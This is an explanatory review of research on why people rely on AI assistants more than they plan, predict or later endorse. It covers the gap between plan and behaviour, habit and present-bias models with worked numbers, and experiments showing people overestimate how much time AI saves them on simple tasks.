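# The gap between how much people intend to rely on AI assistants and how much they do

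## What it means to rely on AI more than one intends

AI assistants, of which ChatGPT is the best known, are programs that answer questions, draft letters, write computer code, solve exercises and give advice on request. People who use them often have at least a vague idea of how much work they mean to keep for themselves, and some then hand over more than that. Researchers in psychology, economics, education and computer science have started to measure this difference, investigate its causes and debate whether it does any harm.

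*Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (Padiyath, Shen and Ericson, 2026) describes a Python programming course at an American university in autumn 2025. In the second week, the researchers asked the 217 students to write their own rules for using generative AI. One student promised to word each prompt so that the AI "only helps me without giving me the answer". Others promised to struggle alone before asking, in one case for 30 to 40 minutes. Nobody enforced these rules. In the eleventh week, 185 students looked back on the term, and 21 of them reported that they had dropped rules they valued, under pressures such as deadlines. This figure is self-reported, and the researchers did not log what students typed.

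In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) gave 37 beginners at the University of Hamburg a Java exercise and a chatbot, and recorded every prompt. Of the 23 students who used the chatbot, 14 began by asking for a hint or for information about a concept, and 9 asked for a solution at once. By the end, 17 had asked for a solution, which could mean pasting in the text of the exercise, so 8 of the 14 who began with smaller requests had gone on to ask for the full answer. We can't tell whether those eight used the chatbot more than they intended, because Rahe and Maalej did not ask students beforehand how they meant to use it. A student who finds a hint useless may also sensibly ask for more.

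### Reliance, overreliance and deskilling

Reliance is what a person actually hands to an AI assistant, so it is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people who make decisions with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought highly of their human teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. One student, who knew that AI makes mistakes, liked being able to check things in private and said, "I use it way more than I probably should."

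Psychologists have an older and broader term, cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines it as using physical action to change what a task demands of the mind, as when someone tilts their head to look at a rotated picture or sets a reminder on a phone. In common usage, it means using anything outside the head to save mental work. People have long left computation to calculators and memory to search engines, and *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* points out that generative AI lets them offload reasoning, synthesis and evaluation too. *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* found that Chinese college students who reported more offloading also reported more dependence on AI, but it treats offloading as neither good nor bad in itself. Whether offloading is good or bad depends largely on which mental function the student delegates and whether the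 student monitors the process.

The term "overreliance" does imply that the reliance is a problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, which is that a person overrelies by adopting an output that is wrong or by delegating where delegation is undesirable. For example, a programmer overrelies by accepting suggested code that has a security hole. The Hamburg students often overrelied. Rahe and Maalej had picked an exercise that their chatbot, which ran on the now outdated GPT-3.5, could rarely solve, and only about 9% of its solutions to the first problem were correct. Yet when students changed their code after consulting it, 54% of the new submissions matched the generated code except in trivial details. Some of this may have been low-effort trial and error, since students could submit repeatedly.

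Unintended reliance is reliance beyond what the person predicted, planned or would want on reflection, so the standard is the user's own. Overreliance is judged by an outside standard, either whether the answer was right or what a teacher, an employer or a profession thinks people ought to do for themselves.

Overreliance and relying on AI more than one intends can each occur without the other. One student in the Python course planned from the start to have AI find the solutions, reasoning that programmers at work will do the same and only correct the output. Another preferred getting marks without understanding the material to understanding it without getting marks. A teacher may well see this as overreliance, since the point of the course is to learn to program, but the students did what they set out to do. Now take a student who resolves to work unaided, then gives in and pastes in an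 AI solution that happens to be correct. This student relied on AI more than intended, but did not overrely as Raees and Papangelis define it, which is to accept incorrect advice. Ibrahim and colleagues write that overreliance is typically unintentional, by which they mean that people rarely set out to shed responsibility. A person can still accept an error by accident while using AI exactly as often as planned.

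Reliance on AI, intended or not, can lead to deskilling, in which a person loses an ability, or fails to acquire one, because a tool does the work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term more narrowly, for the erosion of an ability someone already has, and uses "never-skilling" for cases where the ability never develops. How much a loss matters depends on the skill. Ibrahim and colleagues allow that slower mental arithmetic is no great worry, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They are more concerned about critical reasoning and judgement, which people need to evaluate any kind of information, including AI output.

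### Forecast, plan and preference

A person can use AI more than she planned to, more than she predicted she would, or more than she wishes she had, and the size of the excess can differ in each case. Suppose she has 20 tasks to do in a week. She plans to use AI on 6 of them but predicts that she will actually use it on 8. She uses it on 12, and at the end of the week she says that about 9 would have been right. She exceeded her plan by 6 tasks, her prediction by 4, and the amount she wanted by about 3.

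| Gap | How to compute it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast gap | actual use minus predicted use | 12 − 8 = 4 tasks |
| Plan gap | actual use minus planned use | 12 − 6 = 6 tasks |
| Preference gap | actual use minus the use she would have wanted, looking back | 12 − 9 = 3 tasks |

She expected to exceed her plan by 2 tasks, so she foresaw a third of the plan gap. If she had predicted 12, the plan gap would still have been 6, but the forecast gap would have been zero because she would have known exactly how far she would exceed her plan. This kind of self-knowledge matters a great deal in economists' models of self-control. If she had decided at the end that 12 was right, only the preference gap would have disappeared. Any of the gaps can also be negative if someone uses AI less than expected. Totals also leave out which tasks she handed over, so she could have used AI on exactly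 6 tasks, as planned, but on different tasks from the ones she intended.

Researchers often measure one of these quantities but report it as another, or have it cited as another. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that people underestimate how much they use AI on simple tasks, with a predicted rate of 33% and an actual rate of 47%. To get the predicted rate, however, the researchers asked a separate group of participants whether they would prefer to complete each task independently or with the help of an AI model. This measures a preference stated in advance, which isn't quite a forecast, because people can prefer to work alone and fully expect to give in.

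The word "intended" can also mislead. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) measured the "intended reliance" of 134 industrial decision-makers, meaning their stated willingness to rely on a system for later decisions after trying it out. They did not measure reliance as behaviour, so their results cannot show whether people relied on the system more than they intended.

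Work on smartphones offers a better model of how to ask about the preference gap. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) asked 1,933 American adults whether their phone use over the past three weeks had been too much, too little or about right. Those who answered "too much" or "too little" then gave the percentage by which they would ideally have changed it. About 42% wanted no change, and about 40% would have cut their use by more than a fifth. In the same survey, more than half of the participants felt they used their phone too much, but only somewhat more than a third said that they often or always used it longer than intended. The wording matters because "too much" is a judgement in hindsight, while "longer than intended" compares use with a plan. The answer scales also differed, so the two shares are not strictly comparable, but a reader who mistook one for the other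 would still get the wrong number.

### The intention–behaviour gap

Psychologists have studied the plan gap in other areas of life for decades, calling it the intention–behaviour gap. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) defines a behavioural intention as a self-instruction to perform a particular action. Intentions do predict what people do. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) puts the average correlation at 0.42 across 465 studies, where 1 would be perfect prediction. In 47 experiments that shifted people's intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, behaviour shifted by only 0.36. Most of the gap comes from people who mean to act and then do not. Prestwich et al. (2015) cite a review of exercise, condom use and cancer screening in which, at the median, 47% of those who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who did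 not intend to act did.

Unintended reliance on AI is the opposite case, since the person does more of something than they meant to. The 7% figure offers little reassurance about it, because few people go for cancer screening on impulse. Asking a chatbot takes seconds and seems likely to save effort, so an unplanned snack is a closer comparison. Conner and Norman report that interventions to reduce a behavior have smaller effects than interventions to increase one, and they think cutting down is probably harder.

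### Lapse or change of mind

All of these gaps are hard to interpret because the plan may have been wrong. People make plans about AI with limited knowledge of what it can do, and the tools change quickly. The person who planned to use AI on 6 tasks and used it on 12 may have given in to temptation six times, or she may have discovered that the assistant was good with spreadsheets and revised her plan without telling anyone.

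People may rely on AI more than they intended for a good reason, such as having learned to use it better. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of how much of their work people hand to AI tools, offers a little evidence for this. In follow-up interviews, both participants from the low-reliance group said they had not really known how to use the tool effectively. After seeing examples of other ways to work, they said they would have used it more had they known. These are only two people, but anyone in their position who had set a low limit at the start would have had good reason to exceed it later. Allcott and colleagues similarly say of habits in general that when using something today leads a person to use more of it tomorrow, the cause may be learning that benefits the user.

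An observer who sees only the plan and the behaviour cannot tell a lapse from a revision. Sheeran and Webb list "second thoughts" at the moment of acting as one reason intentions fail, and trace them to ambivalence, unforeseen urges and tempting alternatives. New information could also cause them. Asking people afterwards helps, because someone who has learned something useful should stand by the extra use, while someone who lapsed should regret it. By this test, 3 of the 6 extra tasks in the example would be a revision and 3 a lapse.

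People can also misjudge their reliance in hindsight. Sheeran and Webb describe research in which people undermined their own intentions by finding reasons to indulge themselves. A student in the Python course suspected something similar, writing that the "time-saving" argument had sometimes replaced thinking about the work. A bad exam result could have the opposite effect, making reasonable use look like a mistake.

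### Whether the user's own standard should count

If the extra use of AI produces correct work sooner, one view is that there is nothing to worry about. On this view, departing from a plan is not bad in itself, because people make plans carelessly and drop them all the time. What matters is whether they and those around them end up better off. Research on phones lends this view some support, since it suggests that people can use something more than they would like and still be much better off for having it. Allcott and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value that users get from individual platforms run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

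One reason to judge reliance by the user's own standard is that people's intentions can concern more than getting a correct answer. A student who resolves to ask only for hints wants to be able to program, and pasting in a correct answer does nothing for that. Those who care only about outcomes can reply that ability is an outcome too and should be counted. That seems right, but ability changes slowly and few people measure it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes deskilling as the accumulation of many acts of delegation, each of which may be reasonable and even efficient. Anyone who evaluated those acts one at a time would miss the decline. A person's own sense of relying too much may come before a measurable decline, though it may also be a false alarm.

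If we judge reliance by the user's own standard, we still have to choose between the 6 tasks she planned and the 9 she endorsed afterwards. Allcott and colleagues see a possible case for public policy where people consume more than they would have chosen in advance, which supports using the plan. They also want any remedy to serve users' long-run preferences and leave them room to decide. For AI, the later judgement is probably the better standard because it includes whatever she learned about the tool during the week, as long as she is not just making excuses.

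For some tasks, a person's own intention is almost the only standard for judging whether they rely on AI too much. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements have no clear benchmark of correctness. A man who wants to write the speech for his daughter's wedding himself, but lets an assistant write it, may end up with one the guests like better. If only outcomes count, his complaint matters only as much as his disappointment, but if people's authority over their own lives also counts, he has a complaint even if the disappointment soon passes.

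## Why people might use AI more than they plan to

A person who planned to use AI on 6 tasks but used it on 12 may have misjudged how much help she needed. She may have got into the habit of asking, or she may have knowingly chosen the easier option because it was hard to resist. Using AI on 12 tasks may also have become the right choice by the end of the week, or her manager may have left her no time to work any other way. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they call for different responses. Feedback on her own ability would help with misjudgement and a usage limit would help with temptation, but either could be a nuisance if she was right to change her mind.

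### Misjudged costs and benefits

A person deciding whether to hand over a task has to guess how well she would do it herself and how much the help would add. *Cognitive Offloading* explains such decisions partly by people's beliefs about their own abilities, which can be wrong. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on reminders. Reminders are far simpler than AI assistants, but researchers can calculate how often a participant should use them, which is much harder to do for ChatGPT.

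*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people choose between relying on memory and setting reminders. Across several studies, people chose reminders more often than was best for their scores. Participants drag numbered circles in order to the bottom of a box on a screen, except for a few special circles that belong at one of the other sides. They can keep the exceptions in mind, or they can move each special circle next to its proper side as soon as it appears, so that its position reminds them later. They repeatedly choose between using memory for full points and using reminders for fewer. Suppose each correct circle is worth 10 points when using memory. Someone who gets 55% right from memory and 100% right with reminders averages 5.5 points per circle from memory, so she should turn down reminders at 5 points and take them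 at 6.

Part of the reason is that people underrate their own memories. In Ngai and Gilbert (2026), *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 82 people practised the task without feedback. On average, they expected to get 47% of the special circles right from memory, but got 65% right. They switched to reminders when these were worth about 5.1 points, though their accuracy implied that they should have waited until about 6.7. Another 82 people predicted their score before each of five practice rounds and were told their actual score afterwards. They still used too many reminders, but their error was 0.8 points instead of 1.6. A second experiment with 416 people produced the same pattern, and making predictions without feedback did not help.

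Low confidence doesn't fully explain why people use too many reminders. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, easy practice and encouraging feedback made participants overconfident, but they still used more reminders than they should have. In another, paying participants for their performance reduced the overuse but did not eliminate it. Payment should make no difference to someone who believes that reminders will earn her the most points, so Gilbert and colleagues conclude that people also use reminders to avoid mental effort.

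People may make the same mistakes with AI. One person may doubt her own prose and hand over a letter she could have written well, and another may overestimate the time an assistant saves. These mistakes lead people to exceed their plans only if their estimates change after they plan. A mistaken belief that stays the same all week affects the plan as much as the behaviour. Someone with such a belief might plan to use AI on 12 tasks and use it on 12, with no gap between plan and use, even if 6 would have served her better. She might exceed her plan if she meant to write a report alone but got stuck on the second paragraph and lost faith that she could finish, or if she had counted on a free afternoon that never came.

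Ngai and Gilbert note that some people err in the other direction and set too few reminders, and Gilbert and colleagues describe a study in which older adults showed no significant bias either way. So misjudgement alone gives little reason to expect that people will generally use AI more than they plan to.

### Habit

Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2016) asked one group to answer difficult trivia questions from memory and another to look them up on Google. Both groups then got easier questions, such as the name for a baby goat, and could answer them however they liked. Those who had just used Google were more likely to use it again and turned to it sooner, and 30% of them did not try to answer a single easy question from memory. Because the researchers decided who would start with Google, a personal preference for looking things up can't explain the difference. The effect persisted even when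 participants had to get off a sofa and search on an old, slow iPod touch, according to a 2016 news article from UC Santa Cruz, where Storm works.

Gilbert and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment on reminders. In the first half, some participants had to use reminders and others had to rely on memory. When everyone could choose freely in the second half, both groups tended to carry on as they had begun. A student who asks ChatGPT about the hard exercises on a problem sheet may therefore go on to ask it about the easy ones, which she had meant to do herself. A student who starts unaided may likewise find it easier to continue that way.

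Economists describe habit formation as an effect of past use on present demand. In the model that Allcott and colleagues use, a person carries a stock of past use, and a fixed share of it survives from one period to the next:

next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

Here ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. If ρ is 0.5, 8 extra AI tasks in a deadline week leave the stock 4 higher after one week, 2 higher after two weeks and 1 higher after three. A larger stock makes further use more attractive, so one busy week can raise her use for some time after the deadline.

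Someone who understands how a habit works can allow for it when planning, so a habit alone doesn't make people exceed their plans. They exceed them because of what economists call projection bias, which is choosing as if their later tastes will match their present ones. Understanding the habit may not prevent this, since the phone users studied by Allcott and colleagues predicted their own habits well but barely acted on that knowledge in advance. A person with this bias lets AI handle a few trivial tasks on Monday without considering that this will make it harder to refuse on Thursday.

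### Self-control

Avoiding effort can be rational. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) works out when a rational person should accept AI advice if thinking a problem through takes effort. She should accept it if the AI's chance of being right is at least her own chance minus an allowance for effort. The allowance is the value she places on avoiding the effort, divided by the sum of the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one. If the reward and the penalty are 10 each and avoiding the effort is worth 2 to her, the allowance is 0.1, so if she would be right 85% of the time, she should accept advice that is right 75% of the time. She loses some accuracy but saves enough effort to make up for it. If effort matters as much to her when she plans as when she acts, she will plan to take the advice and then take it.

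People abandon plans when effort matters more to them at the moment of action than it did in advance, which economists call present bias. In the standard model, a person multiplies the value of everything in the future by a factor below 1. Suppose her factor is 0.6, and handing a task to AI saves her effort worth 10 units during the task but loses her skill worth 14 units later. The day before, she discounts the effort to 6 and the skill to 8.4, so she plans to do the task herself. When it is time to do the task, the effort counts as the full 10 but the skill still counts as 8.4, so she hands the task over.

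| When she compares them | Effort saved | Skill lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before, making a plan | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | She plans to decline |
| At the moment of choice | 10 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | She accepts |
| The day before, forecasting her choice with a believed factor of 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 | She predicts that she will decline |

Someone whose factor is 0.6 but who believes it is 0.8 is partly naive about her self-control. She knows that she will be tempted but underestimates how much, so she wrongly predicts that she will follow her plan. A person who knows that her factor is 0.6 makes the same plan, but when she forecasts her choice, she compares 10 with 8.4 and correctly predicts that she will give in, so she has a plan gap but no forecast gap.

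She would also want a limit that stopped her from handing over the task, which economists call a commitment device. From the day before, handing it over looks 2.4 units worse than doing it herself (8.4 minus 6), so she would welcome any limit on her AI use whose burden was smaller than that. The naive person sees no point in a commitment device because she expects to do the task herself anyway.

Economists have measured present bias in tedious work, a reasonable parallel because AI offers relief from effort. In *Working Over Time* (2013), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found very little inconsistency over time in people's choices about money but considerably more in their choices about effort. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin asked 100 people over seven weeks to choose how many transcription tasks to do immediately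 and how many on later dates. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which corresponds to a present-bias factor of about 0.83.

A factor of 0.83 would not break the plan in the example, because 0.83 × 14 is 11.6, which is still more than 10. When AI saves 10 units of effort, a person with this factor abandons her plan not to use it only if the skill she would lose is worth between 10 and about 12 units. Below 10, she would have planned to use AI anyway, and above 12, she keeps to her plan. Present bias of this strength therefore changes only close decisions. To use AI much more than she planned, a person would need a stronger bias or a great many close decisions, and she may well face that many if she can consult an assistant dozens of times a day.

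Researchers disagree about how well people foresee their own bias. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that their participants understood only 9–18% of it. In a 2026 experiment by Cerrone and co-authors, participants chose to do 14% fewer tasks and had predicted 10% fewer, so they foresaw most of the change. Cerrone and co-authors also argue that estimates can be wrong when researchers assume that people are equally self-aware about money and effort. If Augenblick and Rabin are right, people who use AI more than they planned would usually be surprised, whereas if the newer figures are more accurate, most would likely expect it and many would likely want limits.

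Some students expect to use AI more than they want to. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), an interview study of computing students, participants often said they did not want to use AI but felt powerless to avoid it. One compared the temptation to a devil on the shoulder, urging the student to take the grade and spend the time on something else. Students felt ashamed of using AI but used it anyway, and some seemed to feel less able to do the work alone the more they used it. A self-control problem would explain these accounts, but the students also cared about their grades, so temptation may not have been the only cause.

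Without a limit, knowing about the bias can even make things worse. *Doing It Now or Later* (Rabin and O'Donoghue, 1999) analyses people who have to do something exactly once. When the reward is immediate, people with present bias who are naive about it act too soon, and those who are aware of it act even sooner. Suppose a teacher lets a student use AI on one of four assignments, where it would save her 4, 6, 9 and 14 units of effort in turn. Her factor is again 0.6, and she would do best to wait for the fourth. If she is naive, she waits through the first two, because 4 and 6 are both less than 0.6 × 14, or 8.4. She then uses AI on the third, because 9 is more than 8.4.

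If she knows her own weakness, she realises that she would not hold out until the fourth assignment. On the second, she would compare 6 with 0.6 × 9, or 5.4, and give in. She foresees this too, so on the first she compares 4 with 0.6 × 6, or 3.6, and uses AI straight away. Because she expects to give in later, she has less to gain by waiting. A teacher who only warned her about her weakness would not help her, but locking AI for the first three assignments would solve the problem.

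### Dependent and autonomous offloading

The person in the example knows exactly how much skill she will lose, but a real user may not notice the loss, which probably depends on how she uses AI. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* distinguishes dependent offloading, which means letting AI do the core thinking and accepting the result with little evaluation, from autonomous offloading, which means treating the output as a starting point and keeping control of the reasoning. The researchers surveyed 589 people, most of them Chinese university students, three times at two-week intervals. The two ways of using AI were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08), so the same person could do a lot of both.

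Dependent and autonomous offloading each had a correlation of 0.22 with the feeling that AI made work faster and easier. But people who reported more dependent offloading in the first survey rated their ability to work without AI lower four weeks later (a correlation of −0.23), while those who reported more autonomous offloading rated it higher (0.20). *Outsourcing cognition* (Jose, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division into assistive, substitutive and disruptive offloading, but it is an opinion article with no new data.

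If both ways of working feel equally useful at the time, a person gets no warning that she has slipped into the one that is worse for her. She could keep to her 6 tasks and still hand over more than she meant to, by asking for finished answers when she had intended to ask for hints. People who monitor their own understanding may be somewhat better protected. Dependent offloading was associated with letting AI decide what matters and what to conclude, but the association was less than half as strong among people who said they regularly checked their own understanding.

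This evidence can't show that dependent offloading erodes ability. Participants rated their own ability instead of taking a test. The first survey also didn't include those ratings, so people who already felt less capable may have been more likely to let AI do their thinking.

### Changed circumstances

Sometimes people use AI more than they planned because the plan itself was mistaken. Suppose a better model comes out, or a deadline is moved up, and AI's help is now worth 16 units of effort instead of 10. Handing over the task is now the better choice even when she judges it the day before, since 0.6 × 16 is 9.6, which is more than 8.4. She uses AI more than she planned, but she would have planned to hand over the task if she had known about the change.

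Someone who cares about skill may still make such a revision. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) analyses a model of a worker who can move from low to high skill through effort. At low skill, a worker who looks ahead puts in more effort than one who thinks only of the present, but both put in less as AI assistance increases.

People who try a tool may also find that it works better than they expected. Storm's participants answered more accurately when they searched. In one of the reminder experiments, people forgot about 45% of the special circles when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders. Gilbert and colleagues think the fear that such tools weaken the mind is overstated because it rests on short-term evidence, and they point out that refusing a useful tool also does harm.

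People can make a series of sensible changes to how much they rely on AI and still end up with a bad result. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who delegates a share of her tasks to AI. She raises the share when the AI's work is better than hers and lowers it when hers is better. Her skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, grows with practice and fades with delegation. Under the paper's default settings, which put the AI's skill at 0.5, a learner who starts with a skill of 0.4 and keeps delegating 30% of her tasks reaches a skill of about 0.54, slightly above the AI's.

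If she responds to results instead, she delegates more because the AI outperforms her, and so she practises less. Her skill climbs to about 0.43 and then declines, and she eventually delegates everything. She reads her results correctly and feels no temptation, but she ignores how delegating affects her later skill. In this case her original plan was wiser than any of the revisions. With a more capable AI, more combinations of initial skill and delegation lead to this bad outcome. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe the general shape of the process and have not fitted it to real learners.

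Other people can also push a person to use AI more than she planned. Deadlines were among the pressures that led students in the Python course to drop rules they valued. A student may want to write her essays unaided but see classmates who use AI get better marks, or an employee may face a quota that her manager set with AI in mind. Using more AI is a sensible choice for both, even if they dislike the situation. The student might say she wished she had used AI less if she imagined everyone cutting back together, but not if she imagined her classmates carrying on. A personal limit would only put her at a disadvantage, but a rule for the whole class or a different way of marking would help her.

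### Telling the explanations apart

Each of these causes can produce the same total of 12 tasks, so to tell them apart, researchers have to run an experiment or ask her about more than the total.

| Explanation | How she would probably see the extra use afterwards | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | With regret, once she learns how well she would have done alone | Accurate feedback on her own work and the assistant's |
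| Habit | As something she did without much thought | A spell of lower use, with an effect that outlasts it |
| Present bias | With regret, even if she learned nothing new | A limit that she sets in advance |
| Reasonable revision | With approval | Little, unless the tool or the task changes again |
| Outside pressure | As the right choice in a bad situation | More time, or a rule that binds everyone |

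Researchers can test for a habit by paying people to use AI less for a few weeks and then stopping the payments, as Allcott and colleagues did with phones. If only temptation drove the extra use, it should return as soon as the payments end, whereas a weakened habit should take time to rebuild. But use could also stay low because people discovered during those weeks that they could manage without AI. Researchers can check for this by asking participants, before and after the paid period, to estimate how well they perform without AI.

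Researchers can find out whether people expect to be tempted by offering them optional limits on their AI use. People who decline may have no self-control problem, or they may be naive, meaning that they underestimate the problem. Their forecasts of their own use help show which. A naive person should keep predicting too little use, even when she can see last week's record. Someone surprised by a better model will also predict too little, but only until she learns what the model can do. Researchers need several forecasts to tell these two people apart.

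The most direct test for present bias is to offer people the same choice twice, once a few days before a task and once when they are about to start it. If they choose AI more often the second time, and the tool, task and deadline are the same, a better model or a tighter schedule can't explain the change. They may still have underestimated how hard the task would feel, so it helps to repeat the test after they have had some experience of the work.

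A person's next plan can help show why she used AI more than she intended. If she planned to use it for 6 tasks but had good reason to use it for 12, she will probably plan on about 12 the following week, whereas if she gave in to temptation, she will probably plan on 6 again. Someone who has lost hope of keeping to a plan might also write down 12, so researchers should ask how much she would like to use AI as well as how much she expects to. Extra use caused by outside pressure should rise before deadlines and fall in quiet weeks. A person with a self-control problem would still use AI in quiet weeks for work she had meant to do herself.

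## Experiments comparing predicted and actual AI use

The predicted rate of 33% and the actual rate of 47% that Yu and colleagues reported come from three experiments with a total of 2,691 American adults. The researchers wrote 12 pairs of short tasks, each with an easy and a harder version. One pair was adding 27 and 56 or adding seven numbers, and another was naming one Olympic medallist or naming five. Each task takes less than five minutes without help.

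Simple tasks like these are useful for studying unintended reliance. Someone who asks a chatbot to add 27 and 56 has probably not discovered an unexpected benefit of AI, so unplanned use is less likely to reflect a reasonable change of mind than it would be for a long report. The results may not apply to essays, computer programs or medical questions, where AI can save hours and mistakes are more serious.

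### Stated preferences and actual use

In the first experiment, 498 people completed four tasks each. A chatbot running GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model, appeared just below the answer box, and participants could choose whether to use it. The predicted rate came from a separate group, who only read the tasks and said how they would prefer to do them.

The gap was larger on the easy versions (20% chose AI in advance and 38% used it) than on the harder ones (46% and 57%). Some of the simplest tasks produced the widest gaps. Almost nobody said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those who had to find one used AI. More than 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

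The overall gap was not due to a few enthusiasts. About 17.5% of participants used AI on all four tasks and 20.7% never used it, while the rest used it about 48% of the time. When both groups were excluded, however, the gap was no longer significantly larger on easy tasks. Yu and colleagues suspect that people who always used AI, perhaps without thinking, had inflated that difference.

Because the two rates come from different people, they can't show how many individuals misjudged themselves. Everyone might be slightly wrong, or half the people might be wrong by 28 percentage points and the other half exactly right. The researchers used separate groups because people who have just stated a preference may try to act consistently with it. A 14-point difference between samples of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but only a study that follows the same people could show how far individuals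 misjudged themselves.

A bigger problem is that the question asked for a preference instead of a forecast and allowed only two answers. Suppose that 100 people each know they would use AI for a simple sum about one time in four. They will all sensibly answer "independently", so the predicted rate is 0% and the actual rate is about 25%, even though they understand their own behaviour perfectly. This rounding to the likelier answer would also exaggerate predicted use on tasks where most people expect to want help, so it could make the gap look larger on easy tasks than on hard ones. Rounding is a weaker explanation for the result on the word for "enjoy", because people who would each use AI less than half the time could reach 54% only by luck, though that is possible with about 80 people on each task.

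Yu and colleagues also counted anyone who typed even one prompt as having used AI, a measure they accept is rough. Some people wanted to check an answer they already had, and others were curious about what the chatbot would write. These people could have truthfully said beforehand that they preferred to work alone. But such uses would explain the whole gap only if they made up about 30% of all uses and nearly half of those on easy tasks.

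The chatbot's position probably also increased its use. People who stated a preference had only a description to go on and may have pictured opening a separate app. One participant in a later experiment explained, "I used AI because it was there." The layout helps explain the gap but doesn't make it less real. If people don't foresee how tempting a chatbot will be when it is right in front of them, they have still mispredicted their behavior. Use is likely to be lower, though, where opening the assistant takes more effort.

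The effect of the low stakes is harder to determine. People who take paid surveys have little reason to care whether they practise arithmetic, so they may have used AI just to get through the tasks. One participant used it because they were anxious about getting an answer wrong. Participants also lost nothing by going against their stated preferences, whereas a student who wants to learn has a reason to use AI less.

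The experiment is good evidence that people consult a chatbot about trivial things more often than similar people say they would like to. It is weaker evidence that people mispredict their own behaviour, and it doesn't measure the preference gap.

### Expected and actual savings

People might use AI on such simple tasks because they think it will save them time. In the second experiment, 600 people estimated how much time and effort the tasks would take, both alone and with help. The helper was AI for some participants and another person for the rest. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with GPT-4o, and those in the AI group had to send at least one prompt. Participants rated effort on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more effort.

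| | Predicted time | Actual time | Predicted effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| With AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Saving | 55.7 s | 7.5 s | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Yu and colleagues call the error about time a speedup illusion and define it by an inequality. For a given task, let t_H be the average time that people need alone and t_A the average time with AI, and let a hat mark the average prediction:

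t̂_H − t̂_A > t_H − t_A

People have an illusion about time savings whenever they expect AI to save them more time than it does, even if AI is still useful. In this experiment, participants expected to save 55.7 seconds but saved 7.5, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They predicted how long they would take alone fairly accurately, but took roughly twice as long with AI as they had predicted.

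The effect of AI on completion time varied widely between tasks. On the easy versions, people took 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 with AI. Together with the overall average, this implies that AI saved about 25 seconds on the harder versions. It saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 81 on editing a longer text, but added about 35 seconds when people had to name the colour that white and black make.

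To find out where the time goes, the researchers divided the time with AI into three parts:

t_A = t_P + t_M + t_R

Here t_P is the time to write the prompt, t_M the time the model takes to generate its reply, and t_R the time the person spends reading the reply and finishing the task. On average, t_P was 48.7 seconds and t_R was 37.6 seconds, together practically all of the 86 seconds. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,237 people, in which t_M was only 2.89 seconds.

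The choice of GPT-4o matters less on easy tasks than it might seem. A faster model could save at most a few seconds, and a more capable one would be little better at adding 27 and 56. A newer model might still reduce the time people spend reading answers. In a similar experiment, participants had to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example, and GPT-4o tended to give long and confusing explanations. People expected AI to save them more than two minutes on this task, but they took almost two minutes longer with it. An assistant built into the page could also remove most of the prompting, since it would already have the question. The 10-second loss on easy tasks comes mostly from using a chat window, so a different design could eliminate it.

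People predicted effort much more accurately. They overestimated how hard the tasks would be to do alone, but AI reduced their effort about two-thirds as much as they expected, and the reduction was significant on 17 of the 24 tasks. This weakens the conclusion that using AI for simple tasks is inefficient. Yu and colleagues base that conclusion partly on the first experiment, in which people who used AI saved no time and reported slightly more effort than those who did not (2.11 against 1.99). But those participants chose whether to use it. People who find a task difficult are more likely both to use AI and to report more effort, so the comparison makes AI look less helpful than it is.

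When people were randomly assigned to use AI, it clearly reduced their effort. Someone who uses AI because she would rather spend 86 easy seconds than 94 demanding ones is mistaken only if she also believes it saves her a lot of time.

The relief may cause that belief. In the similar experiment, effort fell by 0.61 points, but AI made only three of the 24 tasks significantly faster. The researchers suggest that people feel the work getting easier and conclude that it is also getting faster. They did not test this directly, but it would fit their finding that people who dislike thinking expected AI to save them more time. People expected help from a highly intelligent fellow participant to save only about 11 seconds, much less than they expected from AI, so the illusion isn't simply optimism about any kind of help.

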